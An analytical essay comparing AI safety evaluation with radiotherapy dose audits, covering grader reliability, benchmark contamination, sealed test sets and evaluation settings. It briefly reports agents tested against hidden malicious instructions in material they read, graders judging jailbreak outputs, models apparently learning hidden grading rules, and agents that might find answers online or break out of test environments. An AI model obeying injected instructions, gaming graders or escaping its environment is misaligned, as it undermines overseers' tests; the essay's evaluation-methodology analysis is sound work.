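As part of its third joint test, the International Network compared two model graders with human annotators. The models under test acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, and the graders judged whether their behaviour was safe. Averaged over nine languages, one grader disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. By language, the rates ranged from 15% to 36% for the first grader and from 23% to 41% for the second. These figures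 count only disagreements over pass or fail and exclude cases that the humans could not assess.

Some disagreements were errors by the graders. When a task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the graders classified the request as harmless. Other disagreements arose from the definition of safe behaviour. When agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed them for partial compliance, while some graders passed them because they had not finished the task. The graders were more lenient than the humans in most languages, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

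UK AISI concludes that model graders cannot yet reliably replace people for this kind of work. That is a fair reading, but the 23% disagreement has to be judged against how often two people would disagree on the same cases. It would be a poor result if they almost never did, and a much better one if they disagreed on 20% of them.

The direction of the errors also matters. If a grader is too strict as often as it is too lenient, the mistakes largely cancel in the overall score. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper about safeguards for models that process audio, gives an example where they did not cancel. People and a model grader each labelled the same 500 responses:

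| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The grader and the humans agreed on 91% of the responses. But the grader labelled 45% of the responses unsafe, compared with 37% for the humans, because nearly all its errors were safe responses labelled as unsafe.

Evaluators could subtract the 8 points, and a simple calculation from the table gives this correction a standard uncertainty of about 1.3 points. But the correction would be wrong for a model with a different share of unsafe responses. The grader wrongly flagged 14% of the safe responses and missed 2% of the unsafe ones. With these error rates, it would give a model with 10% unsafe responses a score of about 22%, which is 12 points too high, and a model with 60% a score of about 65%, which is 5 points too high.

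The Japanese part of the joint test contains a more extreme case. Seah and colleagues compare human and model grading of two agents on English tasks that involve sensitive information. In one group of tasks, the user's request was harmless but vague or risky to carry out. Humans passed one agent on 68% of these tasks and the other on 28%. The model grader passed them on 68% and 72%, reversing their order. In another group, the material that the agent would read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Humans passed the agents on 84% and 4% of these tasks, and the grader passed them on 28% and 20%. Each group had only about 25 tasks, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance.

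A grader may also do much worse on outputs that differ from those used to validate it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders on text that AI models produced when researchers tried to bypass the models' safeguards. The graders had agreed closely with humans in earlier validation, but they did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. The sample was harder than an ordinary test run because people labelled only outputs that another grader had already flagged as harmful, and so excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But evaluators count these flagged outputs as successful attacks. In one comparison, the attack that had seemed most effective became the least effective after a correction for grader errors.

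Taking a vote among several graders is not a reliable solution. The same study found kinds of request on which the graders were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. The film participant whose staff agreed with one another within 0.1% had the same problem.

A better approach is to estimate how a grader's error depends on what it is grading. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical model that compares human and AI graders and accounts for features such as the length of a response or the AI model that wrote it. It estimates each bias and its uncertainty. This is similar to the alanine laboratory's correction for the type of beam, except that the laboratory knows the dose and the evaluators have only human opinions.

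### Re-scoring stored logs

The International Network advises evaluators to keep scoring comparable even when they adapt prompts and settings to each model. It also asks them to store full logs of what the tested model did and how the grader marked it. If several sites did this, one organisation could collect the logs and grade them all in the same way, as the Australian service does with film. Like an alanine pellet, a log can be read more than once, so the organisation could grade everything again if someone found a fault in the grader.

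Central re-scoring would remove differences that arise after the model has finished, such as the choice of grader model, the wording of the rubric and the rule for combining attempts. The organisation could recalculate every site's score under one such rule, provided the sites had kept every attempt.

It could not undo differences that arose while the model was working. If a site gave the model poor tools or left its safeguards on, the log records a weaker performance. Seah and colleagues took hacking tests with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens and worked out how many attempts would have succeeded within smaller limits, but no one can work out from a log what a model would have done with more tokens. Similarly, if a hospital puts a pellet in the wrong place, a dosimetry laboratory cannot recover the dose at the right place, however carefully it reads the pellet.

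A central grader also adds its own bias to every result. When several sites test the same model and produce similar outputs, the bias is about the same at each site and largely cancels out in the comparison. It may not cancel out when the models differ, as the reversed order in the Japanese results shows. Central re-scoring is therefore better suited to finding site effects than to ranking models.

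Sites would still use their own graders for their own decisions, and someone should test those too. The film pilot suggests a way to do this. A host could send every site the same human-labelled logs, keep the labels hidden, and compare the results. All sites would be grading the same model behaviour, so any differences would come from the grading. Sites could also mix a few logs with known labels into every grading run, as the Belgian laboratory does with its control pellets. That way, they would notice if a company had updated the model behind their grader.

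### Whether human labels can serve as a standard

The word "benchmark" originally meant a physical mark that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring heights (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). AI benchmarks have no such mark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and contrasts them with temperature scales, which have fixed points such as the freezing point of water. Only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The "true" answer was typically a label from an automated system or another AI model. In dosimetry, this would be like calibrating one hospital's detector against another's without ever involving a standards institute.

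The problem is smaller for tasks whose outcome a program can check. If the task is to obtain a protected file, for example, any two evaluators can agree on how many times the model succeeded. They may still disagree about what that number implies about real attacks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks in general, which, unlike rulers or scales, measure abstract qualities with no definite metric.

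When a grader has to judge whether behaviour was safe, validating it against human labels provides some of what traceability provides: a comparison with something more trusted, a correction and an uncertainty, as in the 8-point example. But the calibration chain ends with the human labellers, because there is nothing more authoritative to calibrate them against.

The gray is also a human convention, but standards institutes in different countries can each produce a known dose from its definition, and when they compare their results, they agree closely. Two groups of careful annotators may disagree about whether a response is harmful because they have different values. Adding annotators would not remove consistent differences of this kind between demographic groups, and Yu and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat them as information rather than noise.

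Even a small change in the definition of a harmful response can change the labels. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. An evaluator who counted only responses that would help an attacker would label many of the same outputs differently. Both definitions are reasonable, so a validation result is meaningful only with the rubric the annotators followed.

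*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that measuring the behaviour of AI systems may have more in common with psychological testing than with physics. If so, a standard for such a measurement would have to be an agreed procedure. Engineering has a precedent in Rockwell hardness, which is defined as the result of pressing a specified point into a metal with a specified force. Laboratories check their machines with reference blocks of known hardness, so their results are comparable even though hardness has no natural unit.

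An AI counterpart to the reference blocks could be a set of logs that a panel has labelled under a published rubric, with the level of disagreement stated for each log. Each site would grade the set and publish its errors. The sites' results would then be traceable to the panel's judgement, which would make them comparable but would not show that a model is safe, because every site would share any mistake the panel made.

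Radiotherapy needed a second kind of evidence for the same reason. A correct measurement in grays does not tell a doctor how much radiation will cure a tumour, so doctors had to learn this from what happened to patients. Yu and colleagues try to make a similar connection by multiplying a model's failure rate by how often real users make the request in question. In their example, a model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful requests, which they estimate amounts to about 1 and 7 harmful responses per 100,000 queries, respectively. These figures have a unit, but they do not show how much harm each response would cause.

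Grading can be the weakest part of such estimates. Yu and colleagues checked the model grader for their own test on teenagers' mental health against an expert on 30 responses and found 77% agreement. With so few responses, the true rate could be from about 59% to 88%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. With a grader this uncertain, a developer or regulator would have to set its limit well below the level it considers dangerous.

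## Phantoms and shared task sets

To compare hospitals, an auditor needs all of them to treat the same object, called a phantom. The best-studied phantom is a model of a human head from the Houston branch of the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC Houston), a US audit centre. Hospitals have irradiated it since 2001, often to qualify for clinical trials. The nearest counterpart in AI is a set of tasks that every model attempts. But a model that has already seen the tasks may pass without the ability they are supposed to measure, while a hospital can still fail even if it knows everything about the phantom in advance.

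### Inside the head and neck phantom

The phantom consists of materials that absorb radiation much as human tissue does. Molineu, Alvarez and colleagues describe a phantom containing a 4 cm wide primary target representing a tumour, a 2 cm wide secondary target representing a lymph node, and a 1 cm organ at risk representing the spinal cord. The primary target contains four point detectors, and the other two structures contain two each. The detectors are crystals that store energy from radiation and release it as light when heated. Two sheets of film record the dose between the detectors.

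*Has IMRT delivery improved in the last 5 years* describes an end-to-end test in which the audit centre mails a phantom to a hospital. The hospital plans an intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) treatment that should give 6.6 Gy to the primary target and 5.4 Gy to the secondary one, and keep the organ at risk below 4.5 Gy. It treats the phantom and returns it to the audit centre, which reads the detectors and film and compares the readings with the plan.

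*The feasibility of CT simulation‐free adaptive radiation therapy* gives one hospital's results:

| Detector | Planned dose (Gy) | Measured dose (Gy) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary target, upper front | 6.84 | 6.99 | 1.02 |
| Primary target, lower front | 6.91 | 7.09 | 1.03 |
| Primary target, upper back | 6.86 | 6.99 | 1.02 |
| Primary target, lower back | 6.92 | 7.08 | 1.02 |
| Secondary target, upper | 5.61 | 5.63 | 1.00 |
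| Secondary target, lower | 5.65 | 5.62 | 0.99 |
| Organ at risk, upper | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.02 |
| Organ at risk, lower | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.03 |

To pass, a hospital needs ratios between 0.93 and 1.07. *On the sensitivity of TG‐119 and IROC credentialing to TPS commissioning errors* explains that only the six detectors in the targets count. This hospital passed comfortably, although all four readings in the primary target were 2–3% high.

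The film shows whether the dose is in the right place. Under the original rule, the edge of the high-dose region near the organ at risk could be up to 4 mm from its planned position. Later audits use a score called gamma, which combines errors in position and dose. The software compares each pixel of the film with nearby points in the plan and finds the best match:

γ = the smallest value of √((distance ÷ 4 mm)² + (dose difference ÷ 7%)²)

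A pixel passes if its γ is no more than 1, and at least 85% of pixels must pass. A pixel that differs from the plan by 5% at the same position has a γ of at most 0.71 and passes. If the best match is 3 mm away and still differs by 5%, γ is 1.04 and the pixel fails.

According to *Credentialing for participation in clinical trials*, the audit centre builds all phantoms of a given type the same way and uses the same kinds of detector, reading system, analysis software and criteria for each. A difference between two hospitals' results is therefore unlikely to come from the phantom.

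To check how the phantom responds to known errors, Edward, Pollard-Larkin and colleagues deliberately moved the metal leaves that shape the beam (*IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, 2025). Shifting random leaves by up to 2 mm changed the average target dose by no more than 2.8%, but opening the whole set by 2 mm changed it by up to 8%. A change would need to be around 8% to fail the audit by itself. The phantom also receives 6.6 Gy at once, while a head and neck patient typically gets 2 Gy per session, which requires the leaves to move faster. The researchers tested whether this matters and found a difference of 1% at most.

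### Pass rates depend on the tolerance

The share of irradiations that passed rose from 66% in 2001 to 88.5% by 2012. Ibbott and colleagues give slightly higher figures for the same programme, about 69% for 2001 and 91% at the time of their 2013 review. Some of these passes were second attempts. In an early set of 94 irradiations from IROC Houston, only 62% of hospitals passed the first time.

*Characterizing the interplay of treatment parameters and complexity* (2023) analysed 1,542 irradiations from 2012 to 2020 and found that the pass rate averaged 92% and no longer improved significantly over time. Hospitals may still have become better at treatment in those years, because their plans became more complex and complex plans were more likely to fail. This also suggests that a hospital could game the audit by making a simpler plan for the phantom than it would for a patient.

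A 7% tolerance is generous when the usual aim is to deliver a dose within 5–6% of the prescription. In *Examining credentialing criteria and poor performance indicators* (2016), Carson, Molineu and colleagues took 156 irradiations from 2014 and 2015 and judged them again by tighter criteria:

| Tolerance for point detectors | Tolerance for film | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% and 4 mm | 90% |
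| 5% | 5% and 4 mm | 77% |
| 5% | 5% and 3 mm | 70% |
| 4% | 4% and 4 mm | 63% |
| 3% | 3% and 3 mm | 37% |

Carson and colleagues consider the second row achievable in practice. It would have raised the number of failures from 16 to 36 without any change in what the hospitals delivered.

In 11 of the 16 failures under the existing criteria, the dose had the right pattern and location but the wrong strength, and it was more often too low than too high. Only two failures came from a badly positioned phantom. Most of the failures therefore pointed to a mismatch between the hospital's planning system and its machine, which could affect patients too. The largest deviations in the British postal audit of IMRT, by contrast, were mistakes in carrying out the audit.

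### What hospitals' own checks missed

Before treating a patient with IMRT, a hospital normally delivers the plan to its own detectors and compares the measured dose with the calculated dose. If this check worked well, it would catch most plans that later fail the phantom test.

A hospital's own check catches very few of the plans that fail a phantom test. Auditors could compare the two results for 855 phantom irradiations between 2003 and 2013. When the phantom test failed, the hospital's check had indicated a problem in only 2% to 18% of cases, depending on how its result is interpreted. The figure ranged from 3% to 54% between types of check. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because no threshold was good at both catching the bad plans and letting the good ones through.

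More recent audits show the same weakness. Glenn, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Photon beam modeling variations predict errors in IMRT dosimetry audits*, reviewed 337 irradiations of head and neck, spine and prostate phantoms from 2017 to 2019. Thirty-one failed, yet every hospital had reported that its plan passed its own check. In two cases with dose errors of about 5% and 7%, the hospitals had found that at least 96% of pixels passed in every beam at a tolerance of 3% and 3 mm, which was nominally much stricter than the auditors' tolerance.

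These figures probably make the hospitals' checks look somewhat worse than they are. When a plan fails a hospital's own check, the hospital usually corrects it before irradiating the phantom, so many of the errors that the checks catch never reach the audit. But the checks are meant to stop bad plans from reaching patients, and all 31 plans that failed the audit had passed them.

Many failures came from the planning system's model of the beam. Kerns, Stingo and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Planning System Calculation Errors*, recalculated the dose for 259 irradiations, using standard data for common types of accelerator. They flagged a hospital's calculation if theirs was closer to the measured dose by 2% on average, or by 3% at any one detector. They flagged 45 cases, or 17%, which they describe as "nearly 1 in 5 institutions". Calculations using the standard data were also more accurate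 on average than the hospitals' own.

Only 13 of those 45 irradiations failed the audit, but those 13 made up 68% of all failures. The other 32 passed despite considerable calculation errors. The phantom test finds faults that self-testing misses, but with a 7% tolerance it also misses many others.

Glenn and colleagues looked for the causes of failed audits by comparing each hospital's beam settings with those of others with similar equipment. One important setting accounts for radiation that passes the rounded ends of the collimator leaves. A hospital with one of the lowest values in the survey had underestimated its dose by 5%. It raised the value from 0.06 cm to 0.125 cm and passed on its second attempt. Another hospital, with an unusually high value, had overestimated its dose by about 7%. It tried again three months later with the same beam model and got the same error.

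Some hospitals that used unusual settings still delivered very accurate doses, so Glenn and colleagues recommend independent testing of each hospital's model rather than one standard model for everyone.

These results are a good reason to distrust a developer's own safety tests, even when the developer is honest and careful. The hospitals had no obvious reason to hide a faulty plan, and their staff had followed their normal procedure. An outside test like the IROC audit is useful because the auditor supplies the test object and detectors and does the analysis. An outside evaluator who reuses a developer's tasks, harness and grader is largely repeating the developer's check.

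### Whether one phantom can represent other treatments

Hospitals use IMRT for tumours in many parts of the body, but US auditors use the head and neck phantom to approve it for most of them. A phantom is suitable for this only if errors that affect patients with tumours elsewhere also show up in it.

*Is the Imaging Radiation Oncology Core Head and Neck Credentialing Phantom an Effective Surrogate…* tested whether the phantom can stand in for other parts of the body. Researchers took 25 plans for the phantom and 25 for patients with tumours in the head and neck, prostate, lung, lining of the lung or brain. They changed ten settings in the planning system's beam model to values that real hospitals had reported, then recalculated the doses for the 2,000 altered plans that resulted. The changes affected the phantom's dose at least as much as the patients' doses, so a hospital's bad beam model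 is at least as likely to show up on the phantom as on a patient.

The study used one planning system and one make of accelerator, and it tested only errors in the beam model. The phantom does not move, so it cannot test how well a hospital treats a tumour that moves as the patient breathes. Pass rates also differ widely between phantoms. Edward and colleagues give about 83% for IROC's spine phantom. In proton therapy, *Trends and Challenges* reports pass rates from 97% for the brain phantom to 57% for the liver phantom. The brain phantom had the tighter tolerance, so a lenient tolerance does not explain its higher pass rate.

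AI evaluators could test their task sets in a similar way. They could change a model or its harness by a known amount, for example by removing a tool or reducing the token budget, and measure the effect on both the shared tasks and a sample of realistic work. If performance fell sharply on the realistic work but hardly changed on the shared tasks, the task set would be a poor stand-in for that work. The experiment would show only whether the tasks respond to that particular change, but the phantom study has the same limitation.

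### When the answers are in the training data

One advantage of a task set over a phantom is that anyone can copy it perfectly for free. But copies on the internet can end up in the text that developers use to train their models. This contamination can raise a model's score without improving the ability that the tasks measure.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for leaked test questions in four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a new question from a public test, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, although none of this was in their input, and one copied a spelling mistake. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full along with its official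 answer.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong. HumanEval, in the second column, is a set of programming problems.

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Original average | Average without leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
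| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but the new averages are not the models' true scores. The correction can be too harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without remembering them. It can also be too lenient, because the matching rule misses any question that a model remembers only in part or in other words.

Models can also learn how a test is marked. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, is to write a piece of music in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden grader checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions give no ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges. The model may have guessed them, since the usual ranges are in any harmony textbook. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers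 edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and Kimi K3.1 still followed that rule.

All of these are capability tests. In safety testing, the effect of contamination depends on what the test is for. A model that has memorised the solution to a hacking task looks more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary restrictions. In a safeguard test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, because the model has learned to refuse the exact requests in the test. Overestimating safety is the worse error, and a developer has less reason to look for it.

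### What a private task set can prevent

The obvious solution is to keep the tasks secret. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this blocks only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model:

| Route | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task itself, perhaps reworded or translated | Keep the tasks private |
| Derivative | The documents on which the task is based | Control the sources, or require facts from several of them |
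| Temporal | The outcome that the model is supposed to predict | Ask about things still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | Many other tasks with the same pattern | Change names and numbers, and report the effect on the score |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Isolate the test and review the logs |

The derivative route is a particular problem in cybersecurity. An evaluator may keep a new hacking task secret, but if the task relies on a publicly documented flaw, the model may have been trained on the documentation. That would spoil a test of whether the model can discover flaws by itself, but not a test of whether it can help an attacker exploit known ones.

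The acquired route differs from the rest because it depends on each run. An agent might find the answer in a file left in the test environment, look it up on the web, or break out of the environment. The people who wrote the tasks cannot rule this out for everyone who uses them, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to record it alongside each score. They had two people outside their team examine 41 documents, including research papers and material from developers. None dealt with all five routes. The two readers often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so the more detailed counts are less reliable.

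### NIST's sealed tests

In July 2026, NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that resembles a shared phantom in several ways. Outside organisations supply a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. NIST holds the data, tests every model on it and publishes the scores with their uncertainties. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes the institute as a neutral third party and says that keeping the data sealed removes the potential for contamination. Sealing does prevent direct contamination, but it cannot prevent every indirect form.

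Participation is voluntary. Any developer can submit a model that works with NIST's software interface and meets the programme's rules. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the institute protects the models and the data as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret.

None of the first three tests measures AI safety. In one, models judge whether a set of genetic variants has been identified correctly, and in another they look for emergencies in video frames. The third concerns quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026), each model receives 641 images, one at a time, with the same prompt. For each image, it gives the probability that the measurement shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST then calculates the mean squared error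 of these probabilities against reference labels that four experts have checked.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists a single unnamed example model, with an error of 0.27 on the quantum dot test. A model that ignored the images and gave every answer a probability of one third would have an error of at most 0.22. The result is a useful trial of the procedure, but AITE has yet to show that it can attract leading developers or produce informative comparisons between their models.

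AITE also reverses the direction of a phantom audit. IROC sends its phantom to the hospital, which uses its own scanner, software, machine and staff, so the result reflects how the hospital works. NIST keeps its tasks and tests the models itself. This protects the tasks and removes differences between sites, but it doesn't show whether a developer tests its own models properly. An AI safety programme would need both a sealed task set to compare models and a set that developers run themselves so that an auditor can check their methods.

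The road map's goals include hundreds of tests and enough security to handle sensitive government data. Similar security would suit tasks about cyberattacks or weapons, which evaluators could not safely publish. But NIST has not announced any such tests, and warns against assuming a model will do as well on new tasks as it did on those in AITE.

### How a test object wears out

IROC has used essentially the same head and neck phantom for more than two decades. Its target sizes, prescribed doses and pass criteria are public, and a hospital can irradiate it repeatedly. This does little harm because a hospital that already knows the test still has to deliver the right dose.

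*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that a benchmark that no model had seen when it was created may be partly contaminated a few months later. It uses a dataset whose questions and answers had stayed off the public web until its formal release. This protects the first round of results against contamination, but not results obtained after publication.

A task set also becomes less useful as models improve. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test that stopped separating the best models once they consistently scored above 90%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful information in such a test comes from the few questions that are still difficult and have not leaked. The phantom's pass rate is also above 90%, but auditors measure each dose on a continuous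 scale, so they can tighten the tolerance and see differences between hospitals again. Changing the pass mark cannot separate models that all answer every question correctly.

Evaluators therefore have to keep writing new tasks. LiveBench, a public test, adds new problems every month. Evaluators can also generate tasks automatically. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked three leading models for memorisation by testing whether they could reconstruct parts of a question that cannot be deduced from the rest, such as the wording of a wrong answer. The models succeeded much less often with newly generated questions than with questions from existing benchmarks. They still guessed some parts correctly, perhaps because the generated questions followed a pattern.

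Unlike a phantom, a task set can become harder when new tasks are introduced, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the models are worse. Examination boards deal with this by repeating some questions from one year to the next, and a sealed AI test could do the same. The evaluators would run a few older models on both versions to measure the difference in difficulty. If newer models then did much better than expected on the repeated tasks but not on the new ones, the repeated tasks had probably leaked and would need replacing.

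## Shared protocols: which evaluation settings to fix and which to adapt to each model

The UK's regional radiotherapy audits show that a common unit of dose is not enough to make results comparable. Since 1993, volunteers have organised these audits in eight regions, each with 5 to 12 centres. According to Misson and colleagues, the volunteers in each region designed the audits around the staff and equipment they had. The regions therefore differed in how they measured, what data they collected and how they reported it.

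The auditors are now introducing national templates for high-energy photon beams, electron beams and low-energy X-rays. Three audit organisations check the method and spreadsheet formulas in each template. A wrong formula would affect every region.

Misson and colleagues don't regard the regional differences as a fault in themselves. Regional auditors were free to develop new tests, and one test, for treatments that place a radioactive source inside the body, was later adopted nationally. AI evaluators have also tried many ways of testing models, and must now decide which settings every site should share.

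### Reference conditions and local practice

Radiotherapy auditors use two kinds of protocol. In a reference test, they fix nearly every condition. In an end-to-end test, they fix the phantom, the prescribed doses and the criteria for passing, but each hospital plans and delivers the treatment in its own way.

If the auditors gave every hospital a finished treatment plan to deliver to the head and neck phantom, the results would probably be more alike. But the test would miss errors in the hospitals' own planning, which it is also meant to find.

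Hospitals can each follow their own practice because they all aim for a measured dose equal to the stated dose and gain nothing by exceeding it. In an AI capability test, better prompts, better tools and more attempts can keep raising the score until the model solves every task. So if each site follows its own practice, the score reflects the testers' skill and budget as well as the model's ability.

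### How each setting changes a score

These settings can change a model's score without any change to the model:

| Setting | How it acts on the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Unclear wording can make the model misread the task or answer in a format that the grader rejects |
| Harness | Determines whether the model can retry failed steps and keep track of earlier work |
| Tools | Open or close routes to a solution; with web access, the model may simply look up the answer |
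| Token budget | Limits how long the model can keep working |
| Reasoning effort | Controls how much the model reasons before it answers; more usually raises both score and cost |
| Temperature | Controls how random the output is, and so how much results vary between runs |
| Number of attempts | More attempts make at least one success more likely and an average more precise |
| Safeguards | Refusals lower the score in a capability test |
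| Serving provider | May compress the model, shorten the text it can take in or run it with faulty software |
| Scoring rule | Decides whether the score reflects the model's typical, best or worst performance |

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs. The AI agents often coped well when a tool timed out or returned garbled data, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail.

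The harness has the largest effect on long tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important parts of earlier work available as the interaction grows longer. A shared harness without compaction would have understated what the model could do. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, switching the harness to Anthropic's Claude Code changed the scores and the costs.

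Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to make a model's answers repeatable, but the International Network warns that the answers can still vary, for example because of how the provider groups requests into batches. Two sites with identical settings would therefore still need to run the evaluation several times each before they could treat a small difference between their scores as real.

The scoring rule can even reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while model B has a 40% chance of solving any task. Each model gets five independent attempts at each task:

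| Rule for giving credit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 50% | 40% |
| At least one success in five | 50% | 92% |
| Success on all five | 50% | 1% |

Model B is more worrying if an attacker can keep trying until something works. Model A would be easier to use for routine work, because its owner could find out which tasks not to give it. All three rules are reasonable, but evaluators can compare scores only if they were calculated using the same rule.

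The Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task. They object that NIST's draft guidance treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The objection is a good one, because a single run of each task could not distinguish model A from a model that solves every task half the time. They also found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

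### Choosing a token budget

The token budget is the clearest example of how much a setting can affect results. OpenAI cites a 59% improvement from a larger budget on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. If that is a relative increase, a score of 40% would rise to about 64%. Two sites testing the same model could therefore reach very different conclusions if one stopped at 10 million tokens and the other at 100 million.

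Performance was still rising at the largest budget in that test. In such cases, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe the result as performance under a particular harness and budget, and call it a lower bound if they make a claim about capability.

A larger budget is not always more realistic, since few attackers would spend without limit. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators also report the expected cost per success:

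expected cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

If an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $2,500 on average. That could be a small sum to a criminal group that expects to steal far more, so a 2% success rate may be less reassuring than it looks. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked.

Even an identical token budget may not put models on equal terms. Models divide text into tokens differently, so 10 million tokens can cover more work for one model than for another, and token prices also differ. Evaluators could set the limit in money or time instead. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) gives the example of RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks at stated time budgets. A time limit suits that comparison, but it also gives an advantage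 to providers with faster computers.

The best solution is probably to report scores at several token budgets. A site limited to 10 million tokens could then compare its result with a better-funded site's score at 10 million. The better-funded site could estimate that score from the logs of its longer runs, but only if the model was not told its budget. A model told it has 100 million tokens may explore more widely at the start than one told it has 10 million.

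### What current guidance fixes

The main US guidance on these choices is a draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released it in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI. They cover how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results.

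NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-2. On 5 December 2026, its list of recent news included several other AI publications but no final version of the document. In November, NIST released another draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" means superintelligence, and uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something.

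According to the Princeton researchers, AI 800-2's principles for test design include comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation). Evaluators will often have to trade these off. Optimising the set-up for each model makes the models harder to compare, and a realistic test may cost more than a simple one.

NIST gives firmer advice on tools. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model could find the answers online. In separate advice on cheating by AI agents, NIST recommends that evaluators standardise what agents may and may not use in each benchmark. This makes results more comparable and cheating easier to catch, since reviewers know which actions break the rules.

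The International Network completed its own document in July 2026, building on NIST's draft. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as a way to make evaluations more comparable. Its central distinction is between how a model generates its answers and how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for the models they compare. Whether they should also use the same prompts and other settings depends on what they want to learn.

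End-to-end radiotherapy audits work similarly. Hospitals can plan the treatment as they like, but the auditors read every phantom the same way.

OpenAI makes the choice depend on the claim that the evaluation is meant to support:

| Claim | Set-up that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
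| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
| A set of safeguards is strong enough | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker, within a stated budget |

Much of the confusion over scores comes from using a result to support the wrong claim. A model's failure in a shared harness is weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. If evaluators tuned the harness separately for each of two models, OpenAI wants them to label the result as a comparison of whole systems, because the harnesses differ as well as the models.

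The documents from OpenAI and the International Network explain how to write a protocol but don't prescribe a particular prompt, harness or token budget. Two sites could therefore follow all of the advice and still produce scores that can't be compared. The British templates are protocols that already specify the measurements and formulas.

The Network's members have not agreed on how far to standardise even their reports. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a 2025 meeting in San Diego, where participants thought report templates could be useful but did not agree on how flexible the templates should be. Evaluations vary widely, so one rigid template would not fit them all. British radiotherapy auditors had a similar problem and wrote separate templates for different types of beam. AI evaluators could likewise start with a template for one narrow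 kind of test, such as hacking tasks with a checkable outcome.

### Tuning without inflating the score

Adapting the settings to each model can inflate its score by chance. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt they use. The best prompt will still score about 59% on average. If the evaluators report that figure, they overstate the model's ability by about 9 points.

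Evaluators should choose the prompt on one set of test items and measure the score on another. The International Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests that evaluators look closely at two to five items to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the final items during tuning, and they should record every setting they tried, including those they rejected.

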